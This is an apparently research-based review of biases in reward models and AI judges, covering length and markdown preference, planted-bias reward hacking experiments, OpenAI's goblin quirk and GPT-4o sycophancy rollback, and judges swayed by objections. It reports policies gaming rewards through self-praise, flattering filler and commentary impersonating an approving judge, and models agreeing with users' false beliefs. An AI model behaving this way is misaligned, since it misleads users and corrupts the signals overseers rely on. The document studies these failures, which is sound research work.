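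To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% figure is unreliable because training had lengthened WebGPT answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%.

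They then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1, whatever they say. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model:

| Data | PPO with the reward model | PPO with length alone | Longest of eight answers, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
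| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models decided these comparisons, so the table shows the preferences of AI evaluators, which may themselves have been biased toward length. But length alone didn't determine their choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118, yet the policy's answers won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

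Human raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Most of the comparisons were hard to learn from, and those the reward model learned to predict confidently were mostly ones the longer answer had won. Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the standard one and won 57% of comparisons against it. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely changed.

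### Whether AI judges have the same tastes

An AI judge that scores answers directly avoids this amplification by a reward model, but it may already favour longer answers more than people do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that four AI judges decided, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. That isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer summary may also cover more of the article.

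Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, separated the two by having a model expand answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so a judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the shorter 20%, and otherwise declares a tie scores +0.40. Soumik ran the same test on answers with identical content in markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and in plain prose:

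| Judge | Bias toward length | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test had 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, and its preference for shorter answers is uncertain. It is clearer that the judges had no shared preference for length. When the longer answer was actually more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. The preference for markdown was stronger and more widespread. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o did so 73–97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people prefer, and newer models have since replaced all five judges.

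In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used more raters and compared AI judges with reward models. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs testing list formatting, but on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. The AI judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. People therefore seem largely to share the preference for lists, but not the preference for vague answers.

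Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched the reward models' training data for the source of their biases. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. As with length, the reward models seem to exaggerate a mild tendency in their labels. The researchers did not have the training data of the commercial AI judges, so the study can't show whether those judges inherited their biases from human preferences or acquired them elsewhere.

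More recent judges don't always give more weight to appearance than people do. *DSArena* (2026) collected votes from people who had submitted their own data for analysis and received two anonymous reports. Three 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) then judged 500 of the same comparisons. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, against an average of 56.7% for the judges, and the one with more pages 68.9% of the time, against 57.6%. On word count, people and judges differed by only 2.9 points. The judges gave more weight to signs of work, such as the number of software tools an agent had called.

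In 37 of these comparisons, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The AI judges picked the more correct report in 29, 25 and 29 cases, while people picked it in 15. But the same judges had decided which report was more correct, so these counts don't establish that they read more seriously than people do. If the judges mistake a careful-sounding list of limitations for correctness, this comparison would count the mistake in their favor.

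Other audits find smaller or mixed differences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges preferred answers that cite varied sources more strongly than people did, and that judges based on Gemma and Qwen also strongly preferred longer answers. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared AI and human scores for the same answers about code. The AI scores were lower at every length, and length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores.

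Judges differ partly because they weigh the same qualities differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges to choose between answers and to compare them separately on 87 attributes, such as detail and clarity. They then fitted a model in which each attribute has a weight:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Here d indicates which answer has more of an attribute, w is how much that attribute counts for the judge, and b is a constant. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analyzed. For one home-workout question, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better, but all agreed on which was more specific. Weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were stable across the two halves of the data. Verbosity was associated with winning in one set of reference preferences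 and with losing in another. So replacing the judge, or the labels used to calibrate it, can change how much length counts even if everyone agrees on which answer is longer.

An instruction to an AI judge can also discourage long answers. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extracted rules from preference data and added the share of rules an answer met to an ordinary reward-model score. Their AI judge counted a rule as met only if the answer was also concise. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 15.1% to 21.6%, compared with 16.2% for a plain length penalty. They tested the rules and the concision requirement together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the requirement contributed.

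### More wins and fewer satisfactory answers

An early experiment at Tencent suggests how an AI judge's preferences can carry over to the model trained on them. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on preferences from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. GPT-3.5 reasoned before scoring and judged each pair of responses in both orders.

About 20 outside annotators compared the resulting answers on 240 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They also marked an answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and effective in helping. Partway through training, the policy won 58.13% of comparisons with the model it had started from, but the share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.92% to 58.33%. Late in training, the policy still won 54.37% of comparisons, but the share of satisfactory answers had fallen to 54.58%.

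A policy can win more comparisons while satisfying fewer people because a nicer version of an already good answer counts as a win. On open questions, 19 of 20 answers were satisfactory both before and after training, yet the trained policy won 85% of comparisons. When asked what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, and the trained one won because it showed the calculation. But when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the original model gave only that line, while the trained one continued with many more lines and an inaccurate commentary, which made its answer unsatisfactory.

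The judge's labels help explain this. They matched human labels on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, where the judge tended to favor detail and style over correctness. Agreement on these two types rose to at least 80% when Li and colleagues gave the judge the correct answers and had it check final answers before comparing the reasoning. The policy trained on the new labels and some added safety data won 56.87% of comparisons and gave satisfactory answers 65% of the time.

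The original drop was only 11 answers out of 240, so its exact size means little. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the decline continued late in training and the average score on four standard tests fell from 47.3 to 39.4. The policy with corrected labels avoided that fall at the same stage. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels for comparison, but their annotators preferred the embellished answers, so human feedback might have rewarded them too.

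### Planting a bias to date the hacking

In an ordinary training run, it's hard to tell which of a judge's tastes the policy is exploiting or when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that makes both visible by adding a known bias to a judge's score:

reward = clean score + α × b

One judge uses a rubric to assign the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer with a clean score of 0.5 that included the feature could receive the same reward as a perfect answer without it.

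The researchers planted four biases, one per run. A lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free", and a tone bias rewarded blessings and reassuring farewells. A self-praise bias rewarded statements praising the answer itself, and a format bias rewarded a rigid structure, such as exactly three sections. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset, using the larger Qwen3.5-27B as both judges.

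They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average reward exceeded the average clean score by a chosen margin and the planted feature appeared in a chosen share of the highest-scoring answers. With α at 0.5, a margin of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers received the bonus. Because any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cutoffs and reported the most common result.

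| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Lexical | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Lexical | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Training on the clean score alone raised the medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3. Every hacked policy scored lower. On medical questions, the tone and lexical biases erased most of the policy's improvement, while self-praise left it well below its starting score. The bias that took longest to find lowered scores the most on both tasks.

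A more general test could easily have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI evaluator to compare answers, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluator favoured some of the same habits.

The policy showed no hacking of the tone bias on instruction tasks or the format bias on medical questions, probably because it rarely wrote a blessing after following an instruction or answered a medical question in the required format, and so had few chances to receive the bonus. This agrees with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that a policy exploits loopholes it already produces, though longer runs might have ended differently.

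### Why some biases take longer to exploit

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the planted feature tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful ones

If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.43, which gives an odds ratio of 0.58. Training reinforces whole answers, so when good medical advice happens to end with "feel free to ask", the closing is reinforced too, and the policy soon produces it often enough for the bonus to matter. When self-praise appears mostly in weak answers, training on the clean score makes it less common, and the bonus must first outweigh that effect.

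The two self-praise runs fit this explanation well. The other four support it less, since their ratios are all close to 1 and the highest belongs to the third onset, not the first. The researchers also say that the pattern held when they changed α to 0.3 and 1.0, but their own figures for these runs show the opposite. In both cases, the format bias on instructions had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on medical questions (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and a much later onset (step 316 against 133, and 262 against 70). The reversal may come from comparing different tasks, or the format may have been harder to find by chance.

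The rewarded format was certainly harder to produce. When the researchers explicitly asked the untrained model for each feature, it used the required words every time, the required tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. This probably explains why exploitation of the format spread more slowly. The share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed this up. On medical questions, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

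Planted biases are useful for studying this sequence, but they don't show how common or strong natural biases are. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, and raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the lexical onset on medical questions from step 133 to step 70. The bonus was also the same for every answer with the feature. A real judge might reward the fifth friendly farewell less than the first, or penalize self-praise unless the answer is otherwise plausible. Natural biases also occur together, and markdown, length and a confident tone may reinforce one another.

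The clean score is not entirely free of bias either, because it came from an AI judge whose own biases were not measured. Two of the researchers scored a small sample of answers using the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring about the judge's overall accuracy, but this check would have missed any bias that the rubrics themselves encourage.

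### Favorite words and the goblins

Human feedback is also a plausible source of at least some of the words that language models overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 32 terms that other researchers had identified as overused by language models, including "delve", and found that human evaluators favored them. It's unclear whether the evaluators' backgrounds or the rating task itself produced the preference.

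OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

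OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the answers containing those words. OpenAI does not say what produced this reward. It may have been an AI judge given a description of the personality, a reward model trained on human preferences, or something else. The case is therefore evidence of how a quirk in a reward spreads, but not that an AI judge caused the quirk.

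OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later supervised training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Once a habit enters such data, removing the original reward is not enough to get rid of it.

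OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had that personality. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to suppress these mentions.

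## Sycophancy in human preferences and in AI judges

Sycophancy changes what an answer tells the user, while padding and goblins mostly change how it reads. The usual explanation is that human raters reward agreement, but this accounts for only part of the problem. Developers can also unintentionally lead an AI judge to reward agreement, so replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy.

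### What human raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's data on which answers people found more helpful. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

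The researchers also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the model's scores for sycophantic and truthful replies. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the bare correction gave no explanation, while the sycophantic reply was the one that another preference model rated most convincing out of 4,096. When the truthful reply explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

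Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' arguments and more often repeated their mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the selected answers repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The preference model had also learned about harmlessness from AI comparisons, so even this classic study of human feedback doesn't isolate the effects of human feedback.

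### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a model more sycophantic. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the prompt contains a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when

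average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers

Both averages are taken over the answers the starting model would write. When β is large, the policy can't move far from that model, and the condition reduces to agreeing answers having the higher average reward.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correcting one. Raters who choose agreement 55% of the time would produce that gap. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, and the agreement rate rises from 20% to 40%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e², and the rate rises to 65%. If correcting answers have the 0.2 advantage instead, the rate falls to about 3% at the same β. A slight preference among raters can therefore greatly change how often the trained model agrees. If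 the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the rate stays at zero.

Strong optimization can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10%, perhaps because they are unusually charming, score 0.5. Agreeing answers have the lower average reward, and with β at 1 their share falls from 20% to 18%. With β at 0.1, optimization is stronger and favors the highest-scoring answers so heavily that the share rises to 79%.

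Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers had asked for both kinds of reply, so these percentages don't describe what a policy would write unprompted. But when they optimized by choosing the highest-scoring of N ordinary answers, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward had favored agreement and decreased on the others, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found changes in both directions.

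Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents amplification, a penalty subtracted from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the first example, the penalty would be exactly 0.2. They did not train a policy with it. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect agreement with false beliefs during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

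They see their results as support for AI feedback and explicit rules, which could avoid the biases of human annotators. But the mathematics doesn't favor either human or AI feedback, because the condition doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. An AI judge that scores agreeing answers 0.2 higher would have the same effect as the biased raters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that human feedback is most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user who holds a false belief will naturally think an answer that repeats it is correct. OpenAI used this kind of feedback before its best-known sycophancy failure.

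On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

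Changing the weights on two reward signals can reverse which response scores higher, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal and 10% on user ratings, the correction scores 0.22 higher overall. With a 60/40 split, agreement scores 0.02 higher.

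OpenAI described this as an early assessment and published no experiment removing one change at a time. It also didn't say whether the primary signal came from people, AI judges or both. The case is good evidence that user satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether a model is sycophantic, but it doesn't show that AI feedback would have done better.

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same signal OpenAI had added to training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

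### How much starts before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured whether a model adopts a user's opinions, gives up correct answers under pushback, and validates people who ask for personal advice.

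Before preference training, each model goes through pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. By the end of these two stages, every sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Much of the behavior was present before fine-tuning. SmolLM3 sided with the user's stated opinion 71.4% of the time after pretraining and 91.8% after both fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning made all three models less likely to give up correct answers under pushback. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave up correct answers from 50.9% to 45.1%.

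All three models learned from fixed preference pairs rather than through reinforcement learning against a reward model, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of long optimization against a reward model. Human preferences may also have influenced the models before preference training. If the example answers used for fine-tuning came from chat models trained with RLHF, the new model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Training after the preference stage might also matter. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

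An AI judge may favor agreement even if it has never had preference training, so choosing a judge without RLHF wouldn't necessarily remove this bias.

### Three ways to sway a judge

"Sycophancy" in an AI judge can mean that it rewards answers for agreeing with the user, that it accepts an answer's claims about its own quality, or that it changes its verdict when someone objects. In training, rewarding agreement teaches the policy to be sycophantic, and accepting such claims teaches it to praise its own work. Changing verdicts matters mainly when the policy or another model can reply to the judge.

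Reward models differ widely in how much they reward agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a user's wrong guess to questions on which a reward model had favored the correct answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On grade-school math, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 59.6% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a related model with 8 billion. The researchers tried to remove the bias by canceling the pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreement from disagreement. This cut the larger Skywork model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one dataset, but raised another model's rate on the math questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

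There is less direct evidence that judges give an answer a higher score because of what it claims about itself. Policies learned to praise themselves when researchers added a reward for it, but that doesn't show how much an ordinary judge would reward self-praise. In the long mathematics training run by Kenton and colleagues, commentary that impersonated an approving judge spread to nearly every solution. The judge was probably rewarding this commentary, although the solutions also changed in other ways at the same time. A cleaner test would have a judge score the same answer with and without a sentence vouching for it.

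*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, measured changes of verdict more thoroughly. It tested nine recent models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe or whether a person or an AI had written a text. After each verdict, the researchers repeated a scripted objection for up to ten turns or had another model argue against the verdict. Scripted objections changed 25–71% of verdicts, and the arguing model changed 62–91%. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2–9%. The most effective opening was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in response to trivial changes, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

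These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary cases, because the researchers selected cases on which judges were likely to be uncertain. They also found that most changes moved away from the correct answer, but this would happen even if a mostly accurate judge changed its verdicts at random. If a judge starts out right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, about 80% of its random changes will be for the worse. Still, the finding shows that arguing with a judge is a poor way to correct it.

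In ordinary RLAIF, no one disputes the judge's verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how models respond to a rival answer and its reasoning when a user presents them in reply to the model's own answer, and when the model judges the two answers side by side. It used multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed. Averaged over eight models, models chose the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's reply and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. When GPT-4.1's original answer was correct, it abandoned that answer 23.5% of the time in conversation and 13.4% as a judge. GPT-4o mini was the only model that was easier to sway as a judge.

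The wording of the objection also mattered. When no reasoning was given, a casual "The answer should be C" persuaded the models 84.5% of the time, while a formal request to consider the same answer persuaded them 24.1% of the time. The models are now old, but the comparison is a reason not to use chatbot sycophancy rates to predict how a judge will behave. A model that gives in to users may be much less likely to do so when it compares two answers, though it can still prefer the one that flatters the user.

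### An audit of human preferences

To study whether judges teach this preference, researchers have to separate sycophancy from deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta did this for both human preferences and AI judges in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their grader, a language model, labels each user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then rates the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. The grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

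They first applied it to three sets of human comparisons. The comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers acting as users, those in Chatbot Arena come from real users of a public website, and those in Community Alignment come from annotators in five countries.

| Human comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
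| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gaps were also positive in all three datasets when two other AI models did the grading, although the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the tilt weak and say it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when users made valid factual claims (a gap of 14.5% in HH-RLHF and 14.2% in Chatbot Arena). They conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery.

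The data are more consistent with that explanation than this suggests. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.36, larger than the 0.2 that raised agreement from 20% to 65% in the example above. The comparison is loose, because the 59% includes cases where the claim was valid, and agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. But a modest preference for agreement in the data could still have a large effect after training, which the audit did not test because it trained no models.

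When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does harm, the gap was 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, 3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the difference fits the conjecture about people rating their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

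### Rubrics that reward validation

The same team then tested whether an AI judge's rubric can make a policy more sycophantic. They started with about 3,600 values and value groups that earlier research had found in real conversations with an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For the top 200 candidates, it also predicted which of two answers a judge focused on that value would choose in 20 test cases. The researchers picked 20 distinct values from those for which it most often predicted the sycophantic answer, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

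Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value, and many of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy even though the request didn't mention it. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that rewarded its opposite, usually accuracy and willingness to correct the user.

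The researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each of these 40 rubrics, and one more with a neutral judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in every run, scoring eight answers per prompt from 1 to 5. After 1,000 steps, each policy answered about 3,300 new messages designed to invite sycophancy:

| Judge's instructions | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Rubrics emphasizing the 20 values | 39.9% |
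| Neutral judge | 37.9% |
| Rubrics suppressing the 20 values | 36.9% |

For all 20 values, the policy trained with the emphasized rubric was more sycophantic than the one trained with the suppressed rubric. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. We would expect this growth if optimization amplifies a preference in the reward.

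The researchers had chosen values likely to show the effect, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy. When they repeated it with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Emphasizing "self-expression," whose rubric asked for answers that make users feel validated, increased inappropriate agreement. Emphasizing "intellectual objectivity," whose rubric asked for direct correction of factual errors, reduced it, as did emphasizing "clinical precision." The match between rubrics and results strengthens the case that a rubric's content matters, but the mixed results rule out the claim that rubrics generally make models sycophantic.

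The effects were also small. The emphasized rubrics raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2 percentage points over the neutral judge, or about 66 more cases per 3,300 messages. The study tested only one small policy and one training method, so it is unclear whether a larger model would learn the preference faster or resist it.

The researchers also gave 14 existing models, with no added training, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The information a deployed model has about its user may affect inappropriate agreement at least as much as a badly worded rubric does, although the models and conditions differ too much for a strict comparison and the synthetic profiles were clearer than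 most real ones.

### The judge or the wording

Every policy had the same judge, so the differences between runs must come mainly from the rubrics. A rubric can therefore encourage sycophancy without any change to the judge. But comparing the runs does not show how much the judge itself contributes. If GPT-OSS-120B favors agreement under any instructions, perhaps because of its own training, that bias would raise the sycophancy rate in all 41 runs, including the one with the neutral judge.

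The judge's training could also affect how it reads a rubric. One judge might take "supportive" to mean kind, while another takes it to mean agreeable. Preference training can affect the rubric's wording too, since a chat model, Claude Opus, wrote it. A bias from that training may have led Opus to turn supportiveness into a duty to validate the user's views. Human preferences could then enter the reward through the rubric, even if the judge applied it faithfully.

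To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary the judge and the rubric independently. They could use one model as the judge at two stages, before and after preference training, and train copies of the same policy with each version under a neutral rubric and under one that emphasizes supportiveness. Suppose this produced the following invented rates of inappropriate agreement:

| | Neutral rubric | Supportiveness rubric |
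|---|---|---|
| Judge before preference training | 36% | 38% |
| Judge after preference training | 38% | 43% |

The judge's preference training alone would add 2 points, and the rubric alone would add another 2. Together they would add 7, so the remaining 3 points would come from the trained judge interpreting the rubric more agreeably. The experiment would need several runs per cell, since the real differences are likely to be about this small. The two judges should also be equally good at recognizing correct answers, or a difference in skill could look like a difference in sycophancy.

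The open models that Yang and colleagues studied would be suitable judges because their developers released a version from each training stage. Those models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, so a third judge, fine-tuned on examples without flattery, would help show how much fine-tuning contributes to the sycophancy. Comparing rubrics written by people with rubrics written by a chat model would test whether it matters who writes them.

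### Telling the judge not to flatter

An explicit instruction can reduce the bias somewhat, whatever its source. In the Meta experiment, many of the suppressed rubrics included an instruction to penalize flattery or undeserved agreement. One penalized answers that "simply agree with whatever the user says". Of the 20 policies trained with suppressed rubrics, 19 gave inappropriate agreement less often than the policy trained with the neutral judge, by about 1 point on average. Part of this difference may reflect general bluntness, since the measure doesn't penalize a policy for challenging a user who is right.

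Sharma and colleagues had found a similar effect without retraining anything. They added a short exchange, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to provide them, before the conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored. The model then selected truthful replies to misconceptions more often, though it was still far from ideal. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it selected without the added exchange were sycophantic, whereas the figure would have been about 25% for a scorer that always preferred the truth.

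OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o problem was also an instruction. While it prepared the rollback, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and reported that this quickly mitigated much of the harm. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its training techniques to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy.

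OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company trained the faulty update. The rule didn't prevent the failure, because the combined reward favored agreement and no launch test checked for sycophancy. After rolling back the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

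## Whether judges favour their own writing, and when it matters in training

AI judges may also favor answers that they wrote themselves or that read as if they had. This bias, called self-preference, has no exact counterpart in RLHF, where people compare answers written by language models. It could matter a lot in RLAIF, because developers often use the same model, or closely related models, as policy and judge. But a judge can favor a policy's writing in general without changing what the policy learns. The bias affects training mainly through how it varies from one answer to another.

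### Recognition or familiarity

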